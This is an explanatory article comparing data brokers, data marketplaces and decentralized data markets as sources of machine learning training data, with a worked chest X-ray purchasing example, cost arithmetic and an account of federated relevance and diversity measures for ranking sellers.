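# Decentralized Data Markets as an Alternative to Data Brokers for Machine Learning Training Data

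## Data brokers, data marketplaces and direct purchase

In a decentralized data market, buyers deal directly with the many people and organizations that hold data. The holders keep their data until a sale, and no intermediary pools it first. Researchers have proposed such markets as a source of training data, the examples from which a machine learning model learns. These markets would compete with data brokers, companies that gather data from many sources and sell or license it, usually without dealing with the people it describes.

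A developer that lacks training examples can get them in several ways. It can copy material from the public web, as the makers of large language models did, and risk lawsuits like those that artists, programmers and newspapers have since brought. It can download a public research collection, if a suitable one exists and the license allows commercial use. It can also pay people to produce new examples, or record what customers do with its own products. A lot of valuable data, such as medical records, factory sensor logs and bank transactions, is hard to get in any of these ways because the organizations that created it keep it internally. An outsider has to buy or license a copy.

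Suppose a company is building software that flags signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. It has 100 suitable images from a clinic that helped with its prototype, and it wants 10,000. Those 100 images are its reference sample, which shows the kind of data it wants. Hospitals and imaging centers hold many X-rays, but selling them is not their business. The company can look for a broker that has already assembled a collection, or it can approach the hospitals directly.

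### What a broker does

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within a law firm, reports in *Understanding Data Brokers* (2026) that brokers collect data from county property records, voter files, retailers' transaction records, loyalty programs, surveys and warranty cards. Some brokers buy from other brokers, so the final seller has no tie to the people described or to the company that first recorded the data.

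Next, the broker matches records that belong to the same person but arrive under different spellings, addresses and device numbers. It then packages the result for a type of customer. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King et al., 2026) describes how brokers build individual profiles and "consumer scores" that mix recorded facts with inferences. Finally, the broker sells or licenses the product. Under a license, the customer gets a copy of the data, or access to it, on stated terms, and the broker can license the same data to others.

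In a well-known case, General Motors sold its customers' driving data to two brokers without the customers' consent. The brokers turned the records into risk scores for car insurers. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, many drivers then paid higher premiums or could not get cover. General Motors later settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, which barred it from selling individual customers' data for five years.

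A broker of X-ray data would likewise sign up hospitals, match each image to the radiologist's report, remove names and duplicates, convert everything to one file format and license the set to anyone building medical software.

The broker charges more than it pays its suppliers, and a direct buyer hopes to save that margin. In principle, the margin covers the broker's work. The broker has found hospitals willing to sell, which the buyer would otherwise have to do. It should also have checked that the images are readable and the diagnoses plausible. It offers one contract in place of separate negotiations with, say, ten hospitals' legal departments. It can also take on liability by promising that it had the right to sell the images and will cover the buyer's losses if it did not. A broker with many customers does most of this once and spreads the cost over all of them.

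Brokers may not perform these services well. In *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data Are Not Following California’s Strict* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, the privacy researcher Jennifer King remarks that the personal data behind commercial profiles are often incorrect. The promise about rights is also only as reliable as the broker's knowledge of where its data came from, which must be limited when it bought them from another broker. The General Motors settlement shows that a regulator can cut off a broker's supply at the source, regardless of the contracts further down the chain.

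Legal definitions of a data broker are narrower than the everyday one and differ from state to state. Francis (2026), in *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage*, counts seven US states with laws specifically about brokers and finds little agreement on who counts as one. California's definition depends on whether the business has a direct relationship with the person whose information it sells, and Texas's on whether it collected the data directly from that person. Oregon does not treat a company as a broker of data about its current or former customers. All seven laws concern personal information, so a firm that traded only in properly anonymized images could be a broker in the everyday sense without having to register.

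### Brokers that sell to AI developers

Data brokers built their businesses serving advertisers, lenders and fraud investigators, and it is not obvious that AI developers buy from them. In California, any business that acted as a data broker in one year must register with the state by January 31 of the next. SB 361, which became law on October 8, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB361* (2025), added new items to the registration form. Among other things, brokers must now report whether they shared or sold consumers' data to a developer of generative AI in the past year, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

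Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 32 brokers that answered yes in California's 2026 registry, which covers business done in 2025. About 570 firms had registered by May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026), so roughly 6% answered yes. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, names nine of the 32 among firms that reported dealings with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The nine include the credit-rating company Moody's, the investment database PitchBook and the web-traffic analyst Similarweb.

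Brokers do sell to AI developers, but the registration form does not show whether the data is used for training. Brokers answer only yes or no, without identifying the developer, the data sold, the amount, the price or the purpose. A broker would have to answer yes even if a chatbot company bought a list of sales prospects for its marketing staff. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which runs the registry, gives a hypothetical case in which a chatbot startup buys data from a broker that tracks shoppers' locations, for use with a retail tool the startup is developing. The example does not specify whether the startup trains a model on the data. The Stanford brief reports that little is known about how generative AI developers use the data they buy from brokers, and no rule requires them to explain this in any detail.

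A "no" is also uninformative, because the question covers only generative AI, which the statute defines as systems that produce synthetic content such as text, images or audio. The company in the X-ray example trains a classifier, which sorts images but does not generate them, so a broker whose only AI customer was that company could truthfully answer no. Lawmakers had considered a broader question, covering developers of any AI system or model, in amendments described by a California State Assembly committee. The registry would also omit a hospital that sold its own patients' images, because the hospital deals with those patients directly.

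The agency has also found brokers filing incorrect registrations, which carry a fine of $200 a day. After EPIC published its list of 33 brokers with foreign dealings, seven of them wrote to say that they had reported those dealings by mistake. Two of the seven, Clay Labs and Warmly, are also among the nine that reported AI sales. The count of 32 relies on similar answers from brokers, so it is only a rough figure.

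Other brokers may be missing from California's registry. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025), a consumer group, compared the registries of four states and found 291 brokers that had registered elsewhere but were absent from California's current list, though differences between the states' definitions may explain some of the gap. The agency's head of enforcement, Michael Macko, told its board in May 2026 that he doubted all the brokers that should register had done so, as Bloomberg Government reported in *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026). The count of 32 is probably too low for brokers that sell to AI developers of every kind, though it could easily be too high for brokers whose data was used to train a model.

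### Marketplaces and direct markets

A data marketplace is a platform where sellers list data and buyers acquire it. One company may run the platform, keeping the catalog, handling payment and taking a fee, without owning any of the data. The X-ray company would browse the listings, choose three or four hospitals and accept their terms. The operator would not need to license the images itself.

A decentralized data market removes the broker and leaves the data where they are. *Data Measurements for Decentralized Data Markets* (Lu, Mohammadi Amiri and Raskar, 2024) describes buyers who deal directly with sellers and use technology for some of the broker's work. The paper mentions smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a record kept jointly by many computers) that can release a payment once agreed conditions are met. It also mentions trusted execution environments, which are protected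 parts of a processor meant to run code on data that the machine's operator cannot read. In such a market, each hospital would keep its X-rays on its own servers, tell the company what it has when asked, and hand over images or access only after the two had agreed on a price. In an MIT thesis, *Decentralized Data Markets*, Lu (2024) aims the design at healthcare and similar fields, where data are scarce and privacy concerns keep institutions from sharing them.

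The word "decentralized" can mislead because it may refer to who holds the data, who runs the platform or who sets the prices, and these vary independently.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data before a sale | Who runs the platform | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data broker | The broker | The broker | The broker, sometimes after haggling |
| Marketplace run by one company | The sellers, or the company on their behalf | The company | Usually each seller, sometimes the company |
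| Decentralized data market | The sellers | One company, a body of members, or shared software | Buyer and seller, or a rule common to all |

In a decentralized data market, data is held by many parties who deal directly with buyers. The market can still have a single operator who decides which hospitals may list, whose images a buyer sees first and how large a fee to take. Blockchain projects can also be centrally controlled. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". They also point out that blockchains do not keep data confidential by themselves, which is an important limitation for a market in X-rays.

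Different benefits depend on different kinds of decentralization. If each hospital stores its own images, a thief who breaks into one server gets only that hospital's images, whereas a broker's server holds everyone's. This protection remains even if a single company runs the catalog. Whether hospitals earn more than a broker would have paid them depends on fees and prices, and storing the images in twenty places does not by itself raise their earnings.

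### The case for bypassing brokers

The idea of paying people for their data is older than the technology. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, argued in *Radical Markets* (2018) that technology companies treat the data users produce as free raw material, and that users should earn money from it as workers do from labor. In *Data Markets to Support AI for All* (2019), Ramesh Raskar of MIT and colleagues connected data markets to machine learning and discussed how to value and price datasets. Lu and colleagues, including Raskar, cite both works in suggesting that decentralized markets could be fairer and more efficient than brokers.

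The paper makes its case in a few sentences and describes each benefit only as something that "may" or "could" happen. Its experiments concern a method for ranking sellers and do not test the benefits. Those few sentences contain four claims.

Lu and colleagues suggest that bypassing brokers may reduce transaction costs, which are everything a deal costs beyond the price, including search, inspection, negotiation, contracts and enforcement. Without a broker, the X-ray company would avoid the broker's margin but might have to find and vet twenty hospitals at its own expense. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a broker can help a buyer find sellers, and that a market without brokers needs new tools to do this. A fair test would compare the full cost of each usable image, including staff time and lawyers, with a broker's quote.

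Lu and colleagues argue that direct markets would intrude less on privacy. They say brokers acquire data indiscriminately and sell them in bulk, while a buyer in a direct market could pay only for the most valuable examples, so fewer people's records would change hands. They also blame large central stores for data breaches, citing Equifax, the credit bureau from which hackers took the records of roughly 150 million people in 2017. An earlier FTC study of nine brokers (2014) found that they typically obtain and share information without consumers' knowledge. But buying fewer X-rays does not protect the patients whose X-rays the company still buys. A test of the privacy claim would therefore need to measure both how many people are exposed and what a buyer or thief could learn about each of them.

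**Payment to data owners.** With no broker taking a share, owners could keep more of the revenue from their data. This partly conflicts with the claim about costs, because any of the broker's margin that goes to the hospitals as income cannot also lower the price for the X-ray company. Both sides gain only if direct dealing saves work. It is also unclear who counts as the owner, since the hospital holds the image, the image shows the patient's body, and a radiologist wrote the report that makes it useful for training. Lu and colleagues refer to both "data owners" and "individual data producers". A market that paid hospitals well and patients nothing would reward data owners but not the individual producers Posner and Weyl cared about.

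Lu and colleagues reason that payment may draw in smaller and more varied sources, which may make the resulting data less biased. For example, a rural clinic that brokers never contacted might list its X-rays if it could earn money from them, and software trained on them might then work better for patients like those the clinic treats. But the clinic may find the payment too small to justify the paperwork, or buyers may prefer a large teaching hospital with better-organized files. Testing the claim would require evidence on who takes part, whose images buyers choose, and whether the trained model makes fewer mistakes on the patients that earlier datasets left out.

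## Estimating what a direct purchase costs

Buying directly saves the broker's markup, but the buyer then has to pay for work the broker would have done. Suppose 20 clinics will sell 10,000 chest X-rays for $200,000 in total. A broker that has already licensed the images adds a 30% markup, or $60,000, and charges a company $260,000. If the company instead contracts with each clinic, and each contract costs it $5,000 in staff time, legal fees and checks on the images, the 20 contracts add $100,000 and bring the total to $300,000. Buying directly saves the company money only if this overhead is below $3,000 per contract, which is the $60,000 markup divided by 20.

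More generally, direct purchase is cheaper when

*n* × *c* + *s* < *m* × *P*

Here *n* is the number of contracts, *c* is the overhead on each, *s* is what the buyer spends looking for sellers, including those that refuse, *m* is the broker's markup as a fraction, and *P* is what the sellers receive. Total overhead rises with the number of sellers, while the amount the broker adds rises with the value of the data. Direct purchase therefore suits a company that buys a lot of data from a few sellers. The table varies the example, again with invented figures.

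| Purchase of 10,000 X-rays | Paid to clinics | Added costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker with a 30% markup | $200,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 |
| Direct from 20 clinics, $5,000 per contract | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Direct from 10 larger clinics, $5,000 per contract | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Direct from 20 clinics, $2,000 per contract, after 40 others refused at a cost of $600 each | $200,000 | $64,000 | $264,000 |
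| Marketplace with a 10% fee and a standard contract, 20 clinics at $1,500 each | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

At $2,000 per contract, the company would pay much less than the broker charges, but the cost of approaching 40 clinics that refuse would cancel out the saving.

Buying directly from a small seller costs more than buying through a broker. The broker's markup is $6 an image, so a $5,000 contract saves money only if the clinic supplies at least 834 images. A rural clinic with 100 suitable X-rays would receive $2,000 for them. The broker would add $600 to that, whereas a separate contract would add $5,000. This weakens the claim that direct markets will draw in smaller and more varied sources, since a direct buyer watching costs will drop those sources first. The broker must also pay to sign up the rural clinic, but it can spread the expense over its customers.

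Repeat purchases favor the direct buyer. Suppose the company buys a new $200,000 dataset from the same 20 clinics each year, and a renewal costs $1,000 per clinic instead of $5,000. After two purchases, it has spent $120,000 on overhead, the same as two broker markups. After the third, it has saved $40,000.

All of this assumes clinics charge the company what they charge the broker. A clinic that knows about the markup may ask for part of it, and a broker that buys regularly may get a discount. The company also gives up any promise the broker would have made about data rights, so it has to get one from each clinic or carry the risk itself.

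### Which costs are largest

The best evidence on how people in data markets spend their time comes from *Revisiting Online Data Markets in 2022*, for which Kennedy, Subramaniam and colleagues (2022) interviewed buyers and sellers on some of the most common data marketplaces. According to the abstract, both sides spent most of their time and effort negotiating prices. The marketplaces did help buyers find useful data quickly. Kennedy and colleagues attribute the high cost of trading to price negotiation and to the effort of working around sellers' much greater knowledge of the data.

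Lu and colleagues cite what appears to be the same survey of data market participants but draw a different lesson from it. They report that it found locating relevant sellers to be a major source of friction and recommended lower search costs for buyers, and they use this finding to justify their method for ranking sellers. The abstract by Kennedy and colleagues instead presents finding data as the thing marketplaces already did well.

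The disagreement may be partly about what counts as search. A buyer can find a listing for adult chest X-rays in minutes and then spend weeks learning whether the images resemble its reference sample. Researchers might differ on whether to call those weeks search or a problem of unequal information. Even so, the abstract offers more support for making pricing and inspection easier than for making discovery faster.

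The interviews are also limited as evidence about decentralized markets, because the people interviewed used platforms where an operator had already persuaded sellers to list their data and had cataloged the listings. If the hospitals the X-ray company needs have never listed anything, the company would have to find out which ones hold suitable images, who at each has the authority to sell them, and whether that person is interested. So Lu and colleagues could be right that search is a serious problem for a market without brokers, even if the survey is not good evidence for it.

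A separate study, *What Is the Price of Data?* (2021) by Andrés Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris, supports the finding about negotiation. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of listings from nine marketplaces and 27 data providers, and fewer than ten thousand were for sale at a stated price. They think this is partly because sellers often leave the price to direct negotiation. They also point to the large amount of free data on these platforms, so not every listing without a price is negotiated.

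Sellers will try to recover their own costs from the buyer. Castro Fernandez, Subramaniam and Franklin (2020), in *Data Market Platforms*, observe that data owners do not know who needs which data and have little incentive to prepare it for others. A hospital, for example, stores X-rays for its doctors to look at, and has no reason to remove names, match images to diagnoses or write documentation for an outside engineer until a buyer appears.

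The work continues after the sale. Datanami (2020), a trade publication, described how companies buy outside data, drawing on Narrative, a company that sells marketplace software. Buyers and sellers have to agree on file formats, units of measurement and how often the seller will refresh the data. Once a buyer has approved a sample, its engineers build software to move the data into its own systems, which can often take months. Narrative benefits if the manual process sounds slow, and the article concerns business data in general, but the problem is plausible for X-rays. Twenty clinics may use several different imaging systems, and the company would have to reconcile the data itself if no broker had done so.

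The overhead on a contract also probably varies by seller and by year. For *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), Zhang and Zhu, two legal scholars at Peking University, did fieldwork on Chinese data deals between 2022 and 2025. They found that buyers who could not verify data relied on signals from the institution selling it, such as its reputation, and that sellers' caution varied with how visibly regulators were enforcing the law. A famous teaching hospital may therefore need less checking than an unknown clinic, and a large fine against one company can make every hospital's lawyers slower to sign.

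Several Chinese cities have opened public data exchanges, but there is little basis for judging whether deals on them are cheaper than private ones. Zhang and Zhu describe a market of privately negotiated deals with no public record of prices or quantities. They add that sensitive deals became even less visible after regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion in 2022.

Zhang and Zhu tried to get around the missing data by simulating a market in which hospitals sell to AI firms. They divided China into 14,526 cells, placed buyers and sellers to match real industrial clusters, and let them bargain in pairs. Language models answered thousands of choice questions in place of human traders, and those answers determined how much weight each side gave to factors such as legal risk. When the law made the buyer liable for harm, total welfare was highest and more firms and hospitals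 took part. The reasoning is that the buyer controls what happens to the data after the sale and can prevent harm most cheaply.

A simulation that takes its traders' preferences from language models is weak evidence about real bargaining, but it does identify liability as something contracts have to settle. Zhang and Zhu describe agreements that divide liability with caps and exclusions, and a buyer dealing with 20 clinics may have to negotiate these terms 20 times. A law that put the liability on the buyer would leave less to negotiate, but the X-ray company would have to budget for the risk.

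### Why there is no eBay for data

If separate contracts are the main expense, an open platform with standard terms could reduce it. In *Markets for data*, Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas (2020) asked why no such platform had succeeded on a large scale. They started from the economist Alvin Roth's work on what makes markets function. A market needs enough buyers and sellers, which Roth calls thickness. Trades have to go through quickly, but participants also need time to compare offers. The market must be safe, meaning that participants cannot gain by cheating, and it must not deal in something that people find repugnant to sell. Koutroumpis and colleagues then rated four ways of organizing data sales.

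| Arrangement | Example | Number of possible partners | Transaction costs | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, one buyer | Acxiom, a consumer data broker | Low | High | High |
| One seller, many buyers | Twitter's data feed | High | Low | Low |
| Many sellers, one buyer | Waze, which collects drivers' locations | High | Low | Variable |
| Many sellers, many buyers | No lasting legal example | High | Low | Low |

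The ratings are judgments based on theory and a handful of cases, not measurements. The explanation for them is still persuasive, and it starts with the weak legal protection of data. In the United States, copyright typically covers how a database is organized but not its individual records. The European Union created an additional right for databases, but according to Koutroumpis and colleagues it had no measurable effect on the industry. Sellers therefore have to rely on secrecy and license terms.

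Those terms are hard to enforce against strangers. A buyer can reorder a dataset, mix it with other data or run a statistical analysis on it, and an outsider may then be unable to prove where the results came from. A seller with valuable data therefore has good reason to deal only with buyers it knows and can audit. On an open platform with standard terms, it would not know its buyers or be able to audit them.

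Buyers have trouble finding suitable data because they cannot tell good data from bad by looking at the file. Koutroumpis and colleagues argue that buyers instead judge data by provenance, the record of where the data came from and what has happened to them since. Sellers on an open platform may hide that record, and some do not know it. Even an honest seller may be unsure whether it has the legal right to sell a dataset assembled from several sources. If buyers cannot tell which sellers to trust, they will offer less to all of them, and the sellers with the best data will leave first.

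Koutroumpis and colleagues conclude that the available designs allow either a large market with little control or a small market with more control. They note exceptions. Financial prices lose most of their value within minutes, so it hardly matters if a buyer leaks them the next day. Some personal data are valuable only when combined with millions of other records. X-rays fit neither case, because an image useful for training today will probably still be useful in five years.

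The table also shows why the X-ray company cannot expect direct purchase to be cheap. Each of its 20 contracts would be between one seller and one buyer, a type of deal with high costs and relatively high safety. The broker makes the same kind of deal with its suppliers, and by going direct the company takes on those costs itself. In return, the company can ask each hospital how it recorded the images and hold the hospital to its answer.

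A group of hospitals could reduce the number of contracts without using an open platform. Koutroumpis and colleagues give the example of the Insurance Fraud Register in Britain, where insurers share records of fraudulent claims through a nonprofit they control. Only members of the insurers' association can take part, which makes the rules easier to enforce. Twenty hospitals could offer buyers a single contract through a similar body, and in the invented example the company would then pay $5,000 in overhead instead of $100,000. The hospitals would still have to pay for the body and agree on its rules. Koutroumpis and colleagues warn that such groups are hard to establish and that some members may try to benefit without contributing.

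### Marketplaces that closed and marketplaces that remain

Microsoft closed its general marketplace, Azure DataMarket, in March 2017 after what Koutroumpis and colleagues call seven years of poor performance. Infochimps began as a data marketplace in 2009. It switched to selling a platform for processing large datasets before Computer Sciences Corporation bought it in 2013, according to S&P Global (2022). Kasabi, another early marketplace, shut down.

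S&P Global, itself a large seller of financial data, puts more weight on practical obstacles than on cheating. It was hard to build one platform for so many subjects, file formats and delivery methods. The datasets that businesses had cleaned and organized were mostly the ones that gave them an advantage over competitors, and they least wanted to sell those. Few potential buyers could easily combine outside data with their own, which S&P Global considers the tighter constraint.

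The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If customers were not ready, a marketplace should do better now that many companies have engineers who train models on outside data. If sellers were afraid of losing control of their data, more demand would not solve the problem, and might make it worse by giving buyers more reason to share copies. Three closures are too few to show which explanation is right. For medical images, the fear of losing control seems the more serious obstacle, because AI developers can handle the data, while hospitals must answer to patients and regulators.

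Some trade continued despite the closures. For *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models*, Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris (2022), two of the researchers who measured list prices, checked more than 190 companies that offered data products online and studied 104 of them in detail. These were 41 marketplaces, 38 data providers and 25 systems for managing data, some of which let individuals sell their own data. Half of the 104 had started in 2016 or later, and 40% had fewer than 20 employees. The researchers classed 29 as expanding their customer base and another 61 as operating commercially.

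The survey relies on what the companies published on their websites, so it is much better evidence of what they offered than of what anyone bought. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris gathered almost two million data products from general marketplaces and similar platforms, but only 10,860 of them, or about 0.5%, were paid. Many of the rest were open data from public bodies or free samples. Marketing and finance were among the largest categories of paid data.

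Some sellers use a marketplace as free advertising. They post an outdated sample and refer interested buyers to their own sales staff. The operator brings the two together but earns nothing from the sale. This may suit the X-ray company, which finds a hospital without paying a fee. If every buyer bought directly, the operator would have to charge for something else or close.

A few large platforms keep growing. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists more than 3,500 products from over 300 providers on its data exchange. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris report that the number of products on AWS and on another marketplace, Datarade, grew by 50% in 2021. These figures weaken the claim that a multi-seller platform cannot last, but they don't measure sales, and a product can stay listed for years without a buyer. *Business Data Sharing through Data Marketplaces* (Abbas, Agahari and colleagues,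 2021), a review of 133 articles, describes data marketplaces as seldom commercially viable.

The platforms that seem most secure make their money from other products. A company that already uses a cloud provider, a mapping tool or an advertising system can buy extra data inside it. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris call these embedded or private marketplaces, depending on the operator's main business. They already have customers, and they can limit copying because the buyer uses the data inside the operator's software. That gives sellers some of the control they lack on an open platform, but it also makes everyone depend on one company, which is not what supporters of decentralized markets want.

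### Why small markets stay small

A new marketplace has to attract buyers and sellers together, because each group has little reason to join before the other. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a clinic must spend $8,000 to remove patients' names, convert its files and get legal approval before it can list any X-rays. One in 20 buyers on the platform wants images like these and would pay $10,000 for a set. Each buyer on the platform is then worth $500 to the clinic on average, so the clinic needs 16 to break even. If the platform has only three, the clinic can expect $1,500 and will stay away.

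The buyer also has little reason to join a small platform. The X-ray company needs images from about 20 clinics, so if a platform has only three, the company would have to find the rest elsewhere and may not bother to register. With the same costs and software, the clinic would join a platform with 30 buyers, where it could expect $15,000, and the company would join one with 50 clinics. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a platform becomes more useful to each participant as others join. It can keep a small market small for as long as everyone expects it to stay that way.

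The effect is stronger for data than for most goods. Once a clinic has prepared its X-rays, selling copies to ten buyers costs little more than selling to one, so a busy market is far more profitable than a quiet one. But data vary so much that even a large catalog may contain almost nothing a particular buyer can use. A company that wants chest X-rays has no use for thousands of marketing and financial products, so the platform needs enough participants for each kind of data.

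Because there are so many marketplaces, each has fewer participants. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris note that each has its own registration process, software connections and interface, which makes it hard for a seller to be on all of them. They suggest common standards that would let marketplaces share listings. Without them, they think a few marketplaces may eventually take over, and the market could end up with a single operator.

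*What Is the Price of Data?* describes marketplaces that attract their first users with free data and then approach commercial sellers. In an earlier version of their survey, Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris identified getting started and growing as a challenge for all the platforms. They found new marketplaces concentrating on a single industry or type of data, where a modest number of participants can be enough. A marketplace for medical images could start this way, although its potential market would also be smaller.

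A large order from one company can make it worthwhile for sellers to prepare their data, just as having many buyers can. If the X-ray company promised in advance to pay $10,000 to each of 20 clinics, every clinic would cover its $8,000 of preparation with a single sale and would not have to guess how many other buyers might come. The profit of $2,000 is small, and some clinics would still refuse. But those that accepted would have images ready for later buyers, who could get them for less, so the X-ray company would have paid to create a market that its competitors can use.

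Lu and colleagues argue that market platforms will struggle to attract enough participants unless new methods lower search costs. Automated search would help the buyer, and a small platform might attract more buyers if searching it cost almost nothing. But automated search would not cover the cost of the clinic's preparation, which has to happen before there is anything to find.

### Markets built on blockchains

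Several projects have tried to run data markets on blockchains, often taking payment in their own cryptocurrency. The 2022 survey by Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris covers their early years. Ocean Protocol supplied software for trading machine learning data, and other marketplaces, including GeoDB and Decentr, built on it. The earlier version of the survey listed Streamr, which trades live data from sensors and other devices, among companies still developing their product. Almost 40% of the marketplaces in the 2022 survey used cryptocurrency for payments, as did 55% of the services that help individuals manage and sell their personal data.

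One of those personal data services, Datum, had already failed, which Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris attribute to the exorbitant cost of storing the traded data on a blockchain. Most of the other projects used the blockchain only to record transactions and kept the data somewhere cheaper, which gave up some control. Koutroumpis and colleagues observe that a blockchain can keep a reliable history of the trades made on it, but a buyer can still sell the data privately elsewhere. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris likewise found it unclear how health data services such as MedicalChain would use the technology to stop copying outside the system.

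Heavy trading in a project's cryptocurrency, or a high price for it, does not show that any hospital or patient was paid for data. A project may issue digital tokens that buyers use to pay for datasets, but people can also buy the tokens because they expect the price to rise. Suppose traders exchange $10 million of a token in a day while buyers spend $2,000 on datasets. Only the $2,000 is data sales, and most of the $10 million has gone to people who were selling tokens.

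The number of datasets listed is only slightly more informative, since listing may cost little and most listings on ordinary marketplaces are free. Even a count of payments can mislead if the project pays its own users to trade. To judge whether such a market works, a buyer or seller should ask how much unrelated customers paid for datasets in the past year, how many bought again, and how much of the money reached the people who held the data.

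## Finding sellers with relevant data

Before the X-ray company can contract with 20 clinics, it has to decide which ones to approach. On today's marketplaces, it would have to rely mostly on sellers' descriptions. For *DaDaDa*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 16,147 listings from nine marketplaces and found that titles and descriptions were the only detailed information sellers gave consistently. Many listings omitted the number of records. The researchers could download free samples for only 255 products, all on Datarade.

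The company cannot tell from a description such as "adult chest X-rays, 2019 to 2024" whether the images resemble the 100 it already has. A broker holding the images could look at them to check, but a clinic in a decentralized market will not let a buyer see them before paying, because the buyer could keep copies. Lu and colleagues propose that buyers and sellers instead compare statistical summaries, which they call federated data measurements. "Federated" means that each seller does the calculation on its own computers.

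### How the comparison works

The company first runs its 100 X-rays through an embedding model, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Lu and colleagues used CLIP, a general-purpose image model that turns each image into 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space.

The company then uses a standard technique called principal component analysis to find the directions in which its points are most spread out. If the points formed a cigar-shaped cloud, the first direction would run along its length. Each later direction is the most spread-out one at right angles to all the earlier ones. Ten directions were enough for most of the datasets that Lu and colleagues tried. The company sends these ten directions to every clinic as its query, a 10 × 512 grid of numbers that contains no images.

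Each clinic runs its own images through the same embedding model, measures how much they vary along the company's ten directions, and sends back the result. The company compares each result with the same measurement on its own 100 images and ranks the clinics.

A clinic has to process its images only once, to compute a covariance matrix, which is a table of how the 512 numbers vary together across the images. It can then use this table to answer each new query with one multiplication, whether it holds 1,000 images or a million. This is why Lu and colleagues think the method could work in a market with millions of participants.

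The method replaces a broker's judgment about which data are relevant, but somebody still has to keep a directory of clinics, as a broker would, and persuade them all to install the software and use the same embedding model.

### Relevance and diversity

Relevance is how closely a seller's data resemble the buyer's reference sample. Diversity is how varied the seller's data are. A buyer wants both, since 1,000 X-rays of one patient could be perfectly relevant but of little use for training a model. Lu and colleagues tested four measures of each.

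Their best measure of relevance, overlap, comes from an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Mohammadi Amiri, Berdoz and Raskar (2022), *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation*. Let *b*₁ to *b*ₖ be the magnitudes of variation in the buyer's data along the *k* directions of the query, and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ the magnitudes in the seller's data. For each direction, the buyer divides the smaller magnitude by the larger. It then multiplies the *k* ratios together and takes the *k*th root:

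overlap = [min(*b*₁, *s*₁)/max(*b*₁, *s*₁) × … × min(*b*ₖ, *s*ₖ)/max(*b*ₖ, *s*ₖ)]^(1/*k*)

The result is 1 if the magnitudes match in every direction, and falls toward 0 as they diverge.

Suppose the query has only two directions, and the company's own images have magnitudes 4 and 1. Clinic A reports 2 and 1. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, so its overlap is √(0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.71. Clinic B reports 0.5 and 4. The ratios are 0.125 and 0.25, so its overlap is √(0.125 × 0.25) ≈ 0.18. The company would approach Clinic A first, because Clinic B's images vary most in the direction where the company's vary least.

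The measure of diversity that Lu and colleagues recommend is volume:

volume = log det(*QCQ*ᵀ)

*Q* is the buyer's query and *C* is the seller's covariance matrix. The paper omits the final *Q*ᵀ from the formula, but without it the result is a 10 × 512 matrix, which has no determinant because it isn't square. The determinant grows with how much space the seller's data fill along the buyer's directions. If the data vary independently in each direction, the determinant is the product of the variances.

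If we treat the magnitudes above as variances, the determinant is 2 × 1 = 2 for Clinic A and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for Clinic B. Both clinics therefore have a volume of log 2 ≈ 0.69, although one has four times the overlap of the other. Volume uses the buyer's directions but not the buyer's magnitudes, so it can't show whether a seller's data vary in the same proportions as the buyer's.

Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues had paired overlap with a different measure of diversity, which they called difference. In each direction, difference is the gap between the two magnitudes divided by the larger one. This always equals 1 minus the ratio used for overlap, so a buyer can't get high values of both in the same direction. The 2022 paper therefore suggests aiming for about 0.5 on each.

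### Results on image collections

In their ranking test, published in 2024, Lu and colleagues used 20 public image datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, everyday photographs and several kinds of medical image. The buyer had 100 images from one dataset. Each seller had 10,000 images from a single dataset, and only one seller had images from the buyer's dataset, so a good measure should rank that seller first.

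A second test examined whether the measures predict how useful the data are for training. It used four medical datasets, showing blood cells, organs, tissue slides and kidney cells, and 500 simulated sellers with 5,000 images each and different mixtures of classes. A model was trained on each seller's data and tested on images like the buyer's, and the test result was then correlated with the measure. The tasks were sorting images into two classes, sorting them into several, and grouping them without labels.

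| Measure | Average rank of the matching seller | Correlation, two classes | Correlation, several classes | Correlation, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (relevance) | 1.18 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Cosine similarity of averages (relevance) | 1.28 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Volume (diversity) | 3.64 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Difference (diversity) | 19.47 | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| KNN Shapley (needs full access to the data) | not tested | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

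Ranking sellers by overlap almost always put the right one first, while ranking them by difference put it nearly last, as the arithmetic would suggest. Some cases were easy, such as telling chest X-rays from house numbers, which the X-ray company could do by reading the listing. Others were harder because six of the datasets were versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, including one deliberate attempt to reproduce the original. In an experiment by Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, the buyer had handwritten digits from 0 to 4, and relevance fell steadily as the sellers' digits had less in common with those, so the measure detects differences within one kind of image. Neither paper tested a ranking of 20 hospitals that all had chest X-rays.

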